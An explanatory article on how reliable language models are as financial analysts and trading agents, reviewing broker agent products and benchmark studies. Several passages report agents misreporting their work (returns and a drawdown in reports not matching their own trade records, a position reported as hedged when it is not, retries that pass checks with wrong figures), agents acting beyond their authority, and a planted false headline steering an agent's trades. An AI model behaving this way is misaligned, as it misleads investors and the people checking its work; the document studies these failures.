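# Reliability of language models as financial analysts and trading agents

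## What language-model analysts and trading agents do

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Investors use these models as analysts and as trading agents. An analyst model turns news, company filings or prices into text for a person to read, such as a summary, forecast or recommendation. A trading agent is a model connected to market data and to tools that place real or simulated orders, so its output can trigger a trade before anyone reads it.

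The same model often does both analysis and trading. The American brokerage Robinhood gives sample requests for its customers' agents in its *Agentic Trading overview*. They include a request for analysis, "Why is ROAR up today?", and a standing instruction to buy $100 of the stock whenever it drops 2% in a day. The customer can catch a mistake in the analysis before acting on it, but the agent has already made a wrong trade by the time anyone checks.

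Some uses fall between analyst and trading agent. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes much research in which another program uses the model's analysis. In one design, the model labels news headlines positive or negative, and the labels directly determine whether the program takes long positions (which gain when a price rises) or short ones (which gain when it falls). In another, GPT-InvestAR, a model answers 27 fixed questions about each company's annual report with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and a linear regression ranks the stocks from those scores. The model never places an order in these systems, but its errors still affect the portfolio. An agent that must ask for approval before each order also falls between the two, because it in effect only recommends trades, as long as the customer actually reads the orders.

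### Who offers them in late 2026

Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on May 27, 2026. A customer connects an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models use outside services, and puts money into a separate account for it (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate one. The first version handled only stocks. Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to company figures in The Information. Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in total.

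*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the number of agent accounts had passed 150,000 by late September. That week Robinhood began offering built-in agents, which need no technical setup, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers can choose from two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol) and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, or around 200 per account, so the figure presumably includes data requests as well as orders.

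Accounts differ on how much control customers keep over trades. Roberts describes approval of each trade as opt-in. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes approvals as on by default. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) does too, and adds that customers will soon be able to let the agent trade on its own. Customers who connected an outside agent could already do that. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent told to act without asking can place trades without confirmation. The company holds customers responsible for the results and states that it does not supervise or audit third-party agents.

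Robinhood's competitors eToro and Public also let customers connect agents. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026, and the German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to the major AI assistants, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The same article reports a warning from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, that agents can act beyond their authority.

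### One decision from start to finish

The public record of DX Terminal Pro, a trading contest that ran for 21 days in February and March 2026, shows in unusual detail how market data becomes an order. Each of the 3,505 participants put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into a vault. During normal trading, only an agent could choose what the vault bought and sold, from a menu of 12 memecoins (tokens that trade on jokes and attention, with no business behind them). *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, who built the system, describes what happened on each agent's turn, which came 12 to 15 times an hour.

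Software first assembled a document containing the owner's current settings, market data, the portfolio's contents, recent trades, some memory entries and the time. The settings were five sliders from 1 to 5 (trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification) plus any strategy the owner had written in plain language. The software also ranked the instructions so that high-priority strategies outweighed sliders, which outweighed low-priority suggestions.

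The model received all of this as text, including the prices, and the way a number is formatted can change how a model interprets it. Zhang and Zhang cite an experiment in which putting spaces between the digits of a price series improved GPT-3's forecasts but worsened those of LLaMA-2, which already splits numbers into digits.

The model, Qwen3-235B, then wrote out its reasoning and ended with a single instruction, in a fixed format, to buy, sell or observe, which meant doing nothing that turn. Over the contest, 7.5 million turns produced about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, or one for every 25 turns.

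A separate program checked that the token existed, the vault held enough money, the trade was within the size limit, and the tolerated slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained) was within bounds. It blocked any order that failed a check. Of the orders that passed and went to the blockchain, 99.9% settled. This figure measures how reliably the system executed orders, not whether the trades were good.

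Two of the controls look alike to an owner but work differently. The trade-size slider only changed the advice in the document, while software enforced the maximum trade amount whatever the model wrote. Suppose an owner sets the slider to 5, where agents typically spent about 95% of the available ether, and caps any single trade at 25%. The model may well order a 95% trade, and the checks will reject it. If the owner had instead typed "never spend more than 25%" into the strategy box, only the model's interpretation of that sentence could have prevented a larger trade. Barton and colleagues use the term "operating layer" for everything around the model: the settings, the prompt templates, the displayed lists and the rules for orders.

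Robinhood's operating layer leaves more to the agent. The tools the company listed in mid-2026 included ones for fetching quotes for up to 20 stocks at a time, retrieving the portfolio and its buying power, simulating an order to check for warnings, and placing the order. The agent has to decide which tools to use, and a stock it never looks up plays no part in its decision. DX Terminal Pro's agents did not face this problem in the same form because they received one prepared document each turn.

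### Market terms

Price data usually comes as rows listing the open, high, low and close prices and the volume for each interval. A daily row of 100, 104, 99, 102 and 1,200,000 means that the stock opened at $100, reached a high of $104 and a low of $99, and closed at $102, with 1.2 million shares traded. The row does not show whether the high came before the low.

A return is the percentage change in value over an interval. A stock that rises from $100 to $102 has returned 2%, or 200 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Volatility is the standard deviation of an asset's returns over a stated interval. If each day's return is independent of the last, volatility grows with the square root of time, so a daily volatility of 2% comes to about 32% over a year of 252 trading days.

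Leverage is the value of a position divided by the money put up to hold it. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $5,000 position has leverage of 5, and loses 10% of that money if the price falls 2%. A 20% fall would take all of it, but the exchange will normally liquidate the position, meaning close it, before the price falls that far.

Drawdown is the fall from a portfolio's highest value so far. A portfolio that goes from $10,000 to $12,000 and then to $9,000 has lost 10% since the start, but its drawdown is 25%.

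The Sharpe ratio sets gains against the bumpiness of the ride. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (what short-term government debt pays, say) divided by the standard deviation of that excess return:

Sharpe ratio = average(R − R_f) / standard deviation(R − R_f)

A portfolio that earns 10% a year with a standard deviation of 12% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 when the risk-free rate is a steady 4%. Doubling the leverage with money borrowed at the risk-free rate doubles both the return above that rate and the standard deviation. The ratio stays the same, so an agent cannot raise its score merely by borrowing.

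A benchmark index is a published measure of a whole market, such as the S&P 500 for large American companies. An agent that gains 8% in a year when its index gains 12% has done worse than an investor who bought and held the index.

### How much to buy

Choosing an asset is half of a trade, and position size is the other half. A common rule, volatility scaling, fixes the amount of money that a typical day may gain or lose and works back to the size:

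position size = daily risk budget / daily volatility

With a $100 daily risk budget, an asset with 2% daily volatility allows a position of $100 / 0.02 = $5,000, and one with 8% volatility allows $100 / 0.08 = $1,250. If someone put $5,000 into each, the first position would typically swing by $100 a day and the second by $400.

The $100 is one standard deviation of the daily move, so losses can exceed it. If returns followed a normal distribution, the position would gain or lose more than $100 on about one day in three, and real markets have more extreme days than that distribution predicts. The rule also doesn't cover whether the asset is worth buying, and it ignores the trader's other positions. It is useful for judging agents because it gives a definite prediction that when volatility quadruples and nothing else changes, the position should shrink to a quarter of its size. A trader with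 $1,000 would use leverage of 5 on the calm asset and 1.25 on the volatile one. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) instead found median leverage of 5.0 at every level of volatility.

### What reliability consists of

Profit over a few weeks is a poor test of a trading agent. If an agent with no skill has a portfolio with a daily volatility of 2%, the standard deviation of its total return over 21 trading days is about 2% × √21, or 9%, so roughly one such agent in six will finish more than 9% ahead. In a contest with enough entrants, several unskilled agents will rank near the top. Even an agent that is skilled at one part of the job may not make a profit. Zhang and Zhang recount an experiment in which a wealth-management firm showed people the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page before they placed their bets. The participants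 predicted the direction of prices correctly 51.5% of the time, about 45% of them lost money, and 16% went bust.

An agent with almost any defect can therefore still make a profit over a short period. A tester learns more by splitting reliability into properties and testing each one separately.

Accuracy is the most familiar kind of reliability. It means that the model's answers match facts the tester already knows, such as the return between two prices or the debt figure in a filing. Calibration means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the forecasts it makes with 90% confidence should come true. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, give an invented case in which calls stated at 90% were right 60% of the time. An agent that buys more when its stated confidence is higher would then bet far too much on the forecasts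 it is most confident in, even if it was right more often than wrong.

An agent's response to relevant data and its indifference to irrelevant wording should be tested in the same session, because an agent can pass either test by failing the other. For example, a program that always buys $1,000 of the first stock in an alphabetical list is indifferent to wording, but it is useless because it also ignores the news. The tester therefore changes something that should matter, such as the volatility figure, and checks whether the agent's order changes. The tester then changes something that should not matter, such as the position of a sentence, and checks whether the order stays the same.

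Before launch, DX Terminal Pro's designers found that the position of a sentence in the prompt affected the model's reasoning. When they moved a sentence stating that every trade cost 2.3% in fees from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of the model's written reasoning that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%. The model, the sentence's wording and the market were unchanged. In related tests, the order also affected trading, as agents skipped trades because they had read about the fee before they read about the market.

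Repeatability means that the same input produces the same decision. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a number called the temperature sets how random the choice is. DX Terminal Pro ran at a temperature of 0.6, so an identical document could lead it to buy on one run and do nothing on the next. Decisions can also change over time because vendors update the models they host, and Ren and colleagues point out that the version a firm tested may not be the version now trading. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations through a range of leading models and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions, but repeatability differed sharply between model families.

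Software can block an order that breaks a limit, but not one that stays within the limit and still goes against what the user meant. In the DX project, some test agents told to "allocate up to 33%" to a token treated the maximum as a target. They kept rebalancing toward equal weights at every turn and paid fees each time, though every order may have followed the rules.

The last property is that the agent's explanation matches the cause of the trade. Ren and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional trade in the chipmaker NVIDIA. On Day 1, an altered headline announcing an upgrade appears in the agent's news feed, and the agent notes in its memory that the company's prospects are good. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5. By Day 9 the position has lost money, and the firm opens a review. The agent's explanation cites the upgrade and sounds sensible. To find out whether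 the headline caused the Day 5 order, the reviewer has to rerun that decision with and without the headline. If the agent buys either way, something else caused the order. If the shares had risen, no loss would have prompted a review, and the false headline could have stayed in the agent's memory and influenced the next order.

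## Tests of how models read prices, volume and order books

A trading agent receives prices as text, so it can misread them before it makes any judgement about the market. Researchers test this by giving a model prices, returns or orders and comparing its output with what happened next or, in a simulation, with a known correct answer.

### How a price becomes tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or groups of digits. The model then looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. A Bitcoin price of 69340 is therefore five tokens for Qwen, but two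 (693 and 40) for a model that groups digits in threes from the left.

Some tokenizers split numbers irregularly because they merge strings that are common in ordinary text. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which 12345 is a single token but 12346 splits into 123 and 46. The model would then receive quite different tokens for two prices a dollar apart.

Grouping digits in threes from the left causes trouble when a number gains a digit. If Bitcoin rises 0.1%, from 99950 to 100050, the tokens change from 999 and 50 to 100 and 050. The first token drops from 999 to 100 because it now counts thousands of dollars instead of hundreds. Commas solve this because the first group counts thousands in both 99,950 and 100,050. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which commas improved models' integer arithmetic by up to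 20%.

Embeddings don't have a number's size built in, either. The lookup doesn't place 153 next to 154, so the model has to learn their sizes from how people use them in text. Dutulescu and colleagues connect this to mistakes such as judging 9.11 larger than 9.9, which researchers documented in 2024. The tokenizer also affects what a model learns about numbers. In an experiment in *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models learned to add six-digit numbers. When the numbers were split into three-digit pieces, a simple classifier could predict from the learned embeddings whether a number was even and what its last digit was, but it couldn't when most numbers were single tokens.

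Newer models avoid much of this problem by calculating in steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes frontier models as using too many reasoning tokens on arithmetic. Agents with a calculator tool can use that instead. But an agent may receive hundreds of prices in one document and is unlikely to write out a calculation for each.

### The same prices in four formats

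Fakhari and Safayani (2026), in *PRICE*, measured how much the format of prices affects a model's forecasts. They gave Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, 96 hourly Bitcoin closing prices and asked it to predict the next eight. They made 1,441 such requests in each of four formats, with the same wording throughout. Their main measure was the mean absolute percentage error, the average miss as a percentage of the correct value.

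| Format | Example | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to the nearest dollar | 54504 | 3.01% |
| Full decimals | 54504.0606666667 | 4.23% |
| Standardized with the training data's average | 0.8423 | 9.43% |
| Standardized separately for each 96-hour window | -1.52752 | 548.36% |

Rounding changed prices above $50,000 by less than a dollar and cut the error by more than a quarter. Fakhari and Safayani suggest that this is because long decimals break into too many tokens. If a tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit groups, the rounded price in the table takes two tokens and the full price takes seven, so 96 prices would take 192 tokens rounded or 672 in full, not counting separators.

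The two standardized formats are harder to judge. Standardizing means subtracting an average from each price and dividing by the standard deviation, and the errors for these formats appear to be percentages of the standardized values. Fakhari and Safayani acknowledge that this inflates the 548% figure, because many of the correct values are close to zero. The same problem affects the 9.43% figure. If the average price is $45,000 and the standard deviation is $15,000, a price of $57,600 becomes 0.84. A 9.43% error on 0.84 is about $1,190, or only 2.1% of the price. The experiment therefore supports rounding prices, but it doesn't show that standardizing them triples the error.

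Fakhari and Safayani compare their final system with nine other models, but none of these repeats the latest price, the obvious baseline, so the comparison shows little about whether the forecasts are useful. Further training on Bitcoin prices made a much bigger difference than rounding. When the model predicted one hour at a time, this training cut its average error from $1,780 to $446.

### Extrapolation from recent returns

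A model can read all the numbers correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The best-documented error of this kind is extrapolation, which means expecting recent returns to continue more than they do.

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o repeat about 1,300 past contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. The model saw 12 weeks of returns for each stock, without names or dates that might have helped it remember the outcome. Its rankings gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times for the human contestants. Both expected stocks that had just done well to keep doing well, but those stocks tended to do slightly worse the next week. GPT-4o also extrapolated from recent returns when it saw price charts instead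 of numbers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar answers about the direction of the S&P 500.

GPT-4o was much better at judging the range of possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues asked it for ranges that should contain a stock's next monthly return 80% of the time, and 76.9% of the returns fell inside. Ranges set at the 10th and 90th percentiles of each stock's past returns would have been slightly closer to the target, at 79.0%. When an earlier survey asked company executives for such ranges for the whole market, their ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

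Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, measured extrapolation in Qwen3-32B, an open model, and then tried to train it away. They gave the model 12 monthly returns for a company in the S&P 500, again without a name or date, and asked for the next month's return. With 51,724 forecasts for 2016 to 2024, they estimated this regression:

F(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + β₀ r(i,t) + β₁ r(i,t−1) + … + β₁₁ r(i,t−11) + ε(i,t)

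F(i,t) is the forecast the model makes at the end of month t for stock i's return in the next month. The r terms are the stock's returns in the month just ended and the 11 months before it. α(i) captures anything constant about a stock, δ(t) captures anything that affects all stocks in the same month, and ε(i,t) is the remainder. β₀ is the change in the forecast when the latest return is one percentage point higher, all else equal.

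Gao and colleagues found that β₀, the weight on last month's return, was 0.394. If two stocks had identical histories except that one returned 10 percentage points more last month, the model would forecast about 3.9 points more for that stock next month. The weights on older returns were also positive but much smaller (0.111 for the month before and 0.025 for the oldest). When the researchers replaced the forecasts with actual returns, the coefficient on last month's return was −0.048, so the stock would actually do about half a point worse on average. That estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be zero, but it is far below 0.394.

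Neither prompt change eliminated the extrapolation bias. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor raised the coefficient to 0.430. A paragraph that defined the bias and told the model to avoid it worked better, but the coefficient was still 0.234.

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples that each paired 12 months of returns with the return that followed. The examples came from 2001 to 2011, and the researchers used data from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a small addition to them, a method called low-rank adaptation. Where an original layer turns an input x into Wx, the adapted layer produces Wx + BAx. The matrices A and B are narrow, so the additions usually come to less than 1% of the model's size.

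After this training, β₀ fell to −0.120 on the 2016 to 2024 data. The model now forecast that recent winners would do worse, as they had in the real data, but the reversal it forecast was too large by a factor of two and a half. Stocks with higher forecasts also went on to earn slightly higher returns, whereas before training they had earned slightly lower ones. But the forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns, after allowing for differences between stocks and between months.

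The training also seems to have introduced an upward bias. The tuned model's average forecast was 2.9% a month, while the original model's average and the actual average were both 1.1%. This might not affect an agent that only ranks stocks, but one that uses the forecasts to decide how much to invest in stocks overall would buy far too much.

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues used artificial series for which they knew the best possible forecast:

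x(t) = ρ x(t−1) + ε(t)

Here ε(t) is random noise with a standard deviation of 20, and ρ sets how much of each value carries over to the next. When ρ is zero, the best forecast is always zero. But the original model's forecasts for the next value had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the noise. Fine-tuning on other series of the same kind reduced this to 4.0. For forecasts two steps ahead, the standard deviation fell less, from 21.2 to 12.1.

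Gao and colleagues tested only Qwen3-32B, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so neither study shows how strongly the models that Robinhood offered in late 2026 extrapolate. But the 2026 result suggests that a warning in an agent's instructions is a weak remedy, and that anyone relying on a model's forecasts should run the regression on that model first.

### Patterns that aren't there in order books

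An exchange's order book lists the orders waiting to trade at each price. Traders can add a limit order, which waits until someone accepts its price, or cancel one. They can also send a market order, which trades immediately against the best-priced orders in the book. A trader who could predict the next event, for example whether it will be a buy or a sell, could profit.

In *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, Chen and Glasserman (2026) simulated a tiny order book with three price levels and 756 possible states. In any state, every event the rules allow is equally likely to come next, regardless of how the book reached that state.

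Chen and Glasserman can prove that a forecast is wrong because they set the probabilities in their simulation. If a model's forecasts for the same order book change with the book's history, at least one of them must be wrong. In a real market, a model that predicts more sell orders after a run of buys may have found a real pattern, and nobody knows the true probabilities well enough to rule that out.

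Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on simulated events. Each training sequence gave a starting order book and a target, then the events that led from one to the other. Some models learned from random sequences, and one learned from the shortest possible ones.

Chen and Glasserman first tested whether the models could produce a sequence that followed the rules and reached the target. They then compared the models' probabilities for coming events with the true probabilities, using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. Total variation is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for a forecast that puts all its probability on events that cannot happen.

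| What the forecaster learned from | Valid sequences | Error, next event | Error, next three events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99.4% | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Shorter random sequences | 98.5% | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Longer random sequences | 95.5% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Simple counts of events in each state | 0.7% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Forecasters that did better on the first test did worse on the second. The comparison is unfair to the shortest-route model, which never saw events in their natural proportions, but the two models trained on random sequences did. The last row is a table of how often each event followed each state in the longer random sequences, not a neural network. It can't steer towards a target, so it fails the first test, but its forecasts are almost perfect. The training data therefore contained the information needed to forecast well, and the transformer trained on the same data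 didn't fully extract it.

Individual forecasts could be much worse than the averages. In one example with 20 possible events, a model gave two cancellations a combined probability of 49%, when the true probability was 10%. In another, the same order book followed two different histories. The model gave a particular buy order a 27.8% chance after one history and a 0.2% chance after the other.

Some of the errors looked like trading signals. Chen and Glasserman ran 12 regressions to test whether past events predicted the forecast errors of the model trained on shorter random sequences. In eight of them, at least one feature of the history was statistically significant. For example, the model predicted too few new buy orders after a history with many of them, as if buying tended to reverse. A trader who acted on this would pay fees to trade on a pattern that did not exist. The errors grew in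 larger simulated order books. A network with 1.5 billion parameters gave similar results to the main one, which had 86 million.

These error rates don't apply to the models in trading agents, because those models have learned from far more than simulated orders. But their forecasts also need a separate test, since a model that almost never breaks the rules of a market can still forecast it badly.

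### Trading on manipulated prices

In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored trades rather than forecasts. They had 12 models trade on historical cryptocurrency prices, first with clean data and then with three kinds of manipulation. One version added random noise to the prices and occasionally tripled the volume. Another also included false breakouts, in which a price passes a level that traders watch and then falls back. A third planted false signals for common trading rules, such as those based on moving averages. The score, from 0 to 100, combined total return, Sharpe ratio, the share of winning trades and drawdown.

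Seven of the 12 models scored between 32.0 and 34.3 in every version, and none of their scores changed by more than 1.7 points. Yuan and colleagues think these models probably traded very little, or just bought and held. Their stable scores would then show that they ignored the market, not that they could resist manipulation. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but a count of each model's trades could.

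GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored between about 46 and 49 throughout, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as active trading that the manipulation didn't disturb, rather than inactivity. Gemma 3 27B had the best score on clean data (62.7) but fell to 34.2 with added noise. GPT-4o scored higher on data with planted signals (49.1) than on clean data (43.1). Each model ran once and there were only six crypto tasks, so I would not read much into either change.

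Longer reasoning didn't help with trading either. When Yuan and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering, its score for retrieving financial facts rose from 14.4 to 40.5, but its crypto score rose by only 0.3 points. They tested only this model, which was one of the seven with flat scores, so reasoning might still help a model that trades actively. Fakhari and Safayani also saw no benefit when they asked a small GPT model to analyse Bitcoin prices before forecasting them. Its average error was $538, compared with $519 when it answered directly. But the analysis prompt also asked for all eight prices at once, which may have made the task harder.

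TraderBench included questions on options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. All 12 models scored between 80 and 93 on working out an option position's possible profit and loss, but only between 18 and 53 on the "Greeks", which measure how an option's value responds to market changes. The models had a pricing tool for the Greeks, so Yuan and colleagues suspect that the models gave it the wrong inputs or misread its output.

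Such a mistake can leave a trader unknowingly exposed to price moves. Delta, one of the Greeks, is the change in an option's price when the share price rises by $1. A trader with options to buy 1,000 shares and a delta of 0.6 can offset small price moves by selling 600 borrowed shares. An agent that miscalculates the delta as 0.3 will sell only 300 and report the position as hedged.

### Options data without names or dates

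Regan and Xie (2025), in *Inferring Latent Market Forces*, offer more favourable evidence. They tested whether a model could recognize a market mechanism from numbers alone. The mechanism involves gamma, the rate at which delta changes as the share price moves. Suppose a dealer has sold options to buy 1,000 shares and holds 600 shares as a hedge, because delta is 0.6. If the price rises and delta goes to 0.7, the dealer has to buy another 100 shares. If the price falls, the dealer has to sell. Dealers in this position have negative gamma, and their hedging amplifies price moves.

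Regan and Xie tested a model on 242 trading days of options data from 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They replaced the dates and the fund's name with generic labels and removed mentions of news, so the model couldn't rely on its memory of particular days. They kept the estimated gamma exposure, the current price and a few related figures, and asked whether the model detected any structural market mechanics. Averaged over three descriptions of the mechanism, it detected them 71.5% of the time. When the prompt labelled the gamma as negative and hinted at the pattern, the rate rose to 100%.

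The study estimated that dealers had negative gamma on all 242 days, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Without days of positive gamma, the study can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm. A better test would include such days.

Two other results are weaker than they look. Regan and Xie report that 91.2% of the model's detections came true in the market, but the figure is 41.6% in their breakdown by specific criteria, such as a move of more than 0.3% the next day. They also report that the model explained the mechanism correctly every time. But they describe dealers as selling as prices rise and buying as prices fall, which is backwards, and their example of a correct explanation makes the same mistake. The study shows that a model can often connect a gamma figure with dealers' hedging without being given a date or name, but not that it can tell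 when the mechanism is absent.

### Volume

None of these studies changes volume alone. TraderBench combined volume jumps with noise in the prices, so a change in a model's score can't be attributed to volume alone. Fakhari and Safayani collected volume data but gave their model only closing prices, and the two studies of extrapolation gave their models returns or price charts without volume. The simulated order book contains order sizes, but Chen and Glasserman didn't test how a model responds to the total amount traded.

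A tester could easily check directly whether an agent accounts for trading volume by showing it the same prices twice, once with $200 million of daily trading in the stock and once with $2 million, and asking it to invest $1 million each time. The order would be 0.5% of a day's trading in the first case and 50% in the second, where it would probably push the price up before the agent had finished buying. A reliable agent should make the second order smaller or spread it over several days.

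## Tests of company analysis, stock selection and diversification

Analysts learn about an American company's business largely from the reports it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, such as the annual 10-K and the quarterly 10-Q, since prices and trading volume reveal little about it. Many questions about these filings have one correct answer, so a tester can measure how often a model finds it.

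### Copying a figure from a filing

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The models answered 1,000 questions about 90 filings from 45 large companies. Each question came with three pages of text. The model had to give the requested figure, its scale (such as millions), the page, and an exact quote containing the figure, or answer that the figure wasn't there. A program checked whether the quote appeared on the page and contained the number.

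The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly and with valid evidence, and the worst did so for 17.1%. Every model also gave wrong answers that passed the program's checks. In 57% of these, the scale or unit was wrong, as when a model reads 1,250 in a table headed "in millions" as $1,250. Another 30% took the wrong figure from the correct line. For example, when asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line but answered −2,874 (in millions) instead of 3,145, which was in the next column.

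Nandula tried two remedies. In the first, the program showed the model which check its answer had failed and let it try again. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of undetected errors never fell, and for four models it rose significantly. A model can pass the second time by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number. The second remedy, letting the models reason before answering, reduced undetected errors in all five of the ranked models that had a reasoning mode. In Qwen3.5-9B, they fell from 36 to 16 per 1,000 answers.

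Checking one model's answers against a second model's isn't dependable either. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines four open-weight models that read 15,600 annual reports for debt covenants, the conditions a borrower agrees to meet. Models can misread a passage in the same way and so agree on a wrong answer, which makes the mistake look confirmed.

Large models do very well on the simpler task of checking claims against 10-K excerpts. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark called ClaimBench with 1,960 such claims, some of which it made false by changing a word or two. A model has to decide whether the excerpt supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. According to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, language models scored between 99.2% and 100%. But the models are given the right passage and the claim, and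 much of an analyst's work is finding the passage and writing the claim.

### Answering an analyst's questions

Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark gives a model a question, up to two hours to answer it, and six tools, including a search of company filings, a calculator and a price history. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* describes the questions as suited to a second- or third-year investment banking analyst.

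In one of them, the model must work out whether the health insurer Centene owed its customers a rebate in 2025 or 2020, and in which year it came closer to owing one. Insurers owe rebates if they spend too little of their premiums on medical care, and the minimum for many plans is 85%. Centene spent $157.7 billion out of $171.6 billion in 2025 (91.9%) and $86.3 billion out of $100.1 billion in 2020 (86.2%). The company as a whole was therefore above the minimum in both years and closer to it in 2020. The filing also gives a larger revenue figure that includes services. A model that divided by that figure would get 83.1% for 2020 and wrongly place Centene below the minimum.

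A jury of three language models grades each answer against a list of checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", and an answer that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise it gets partial credit. The best scores on version 2, which Vals AI ran until late October 2026, varied widely with the type of question:

| Type of question | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| General quantitative | Compare how long Home Depot and Lowe's hold their inventory | 81.8% |
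| Market analysis | Measure how a stock reacted to the announced sale of a business | 79.7% |
| Comparables | Rank large US banks by capital above the required minimum | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Work out the valuations paid in recent takeovers | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Value a company from its forecast cash flows | 34.5% |

Models did worst on tasks such as valuations, where one answer depends on many earlier figures and choices. Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score, 65.4%. When Vals AI gave credit only to answers that passed every check, the best score fell to 50.9% or 55.8% (the company gives both figures).

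The models that Robinhood offered for its built-in agents in September 2026 scored noticeably lower: Opus 4.8 got 53.9%, GPT-6 Luna 49.9% and GPT-6 Sol 49.1%. Robinhood's agents have different tools, so they might do better or worse. Price did not reliably indicate quality, since Sol cost $2.12 per question and Luna, which scored slightly higher, cost 12 cents.

Version 2.1 has revised questions and new judges, so its scores aren't directly comparable. By late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 69.5%, and Gemini 4 Neon had 68.6%.

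### Building a backtest

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. Agents can now write the code for a backtest in minutes, and a customer may use the result to decide whether to adopt the strategy.

*Market-Bench* (Srivastava, Jung and Mateega, 2025) had 13 models write code for three trading strategies from written descriptions, then compared the code's results with those of a correct version. One strategy placed scheduled orders for Microsoft shares. Another was a pairs trade, which bought Coca-Cola and sold Pepsi, or the reverse, when the gap between their prices was unusually wide. The third used Microsoft shares to hedge options. The code had to track the shares it had already bought in the simulation so that it couldn't buy the same ones twice.

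The models date from late 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the experiment shows that code can run and still be wrong. Qwen3 Max's code for the pairs trade ran in all five rounds, yet its average error was about 409 million, compared with 52 for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova Premier never produced working code for this strategy but still ranked fourth, because Srivastava and colleagues gave failed attempts an error of 133, the error that comes from repeating the starting values throughout. Nine models had larger average errors. Code can also run without ever placing an order, so *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) requires a strategy to make trades on historical data.

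Real customers rarely describe everything they want, so *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play a customer with a particular strategy in mind. The customer starts with a vague request and reveals details only when the agent asks about them or proposes something. The agent has to find its own market data, use nothing from after a stated date, and deliver a backtest and a report. Programs then check the files, and a language model judges matters such as whether the strategy is clearly defined. Failing any of 15 essential checks fails the session.

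Cao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 in their makers' coding tools, with ten tasks and three sessions per task. They also tested Opus 5.5 without tools. None of the 150 sessions passed. In 25 of the 120 sessions with tools, the agent delivered the strategy the customer wanted. In 15 of those 25, it also used only data from before the stated date, and in 14 of those 15, it also placed each trade only after its signal. In none of the 120 did the agent deliver a trade record that reproduced its reported returns.

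The conditions were strict. Agents had five minutes per turn, and 70% of turns ran out of time. Almost every session failed two completeness checks. Even without those checks, only two sessions would have passed, and the returns reported in those two didn't match the trades. Two financial experts reviewed 60 of the failed sessions and attributed 53 of the failures to the agent.

The simulated customer was satisfied in 35 sessions, all of which failed at least one of the programs' checks. In one of these, the customer wanted to buy stocks that had recently fallen, hoping for a rebound, but Kimi K3 chose stocks that had risen over the past 21 days. Its report gave a maximum drawdown of 18.96%, but the portfolio values it delivered showed 21.91%, above the customer's 20% limit.

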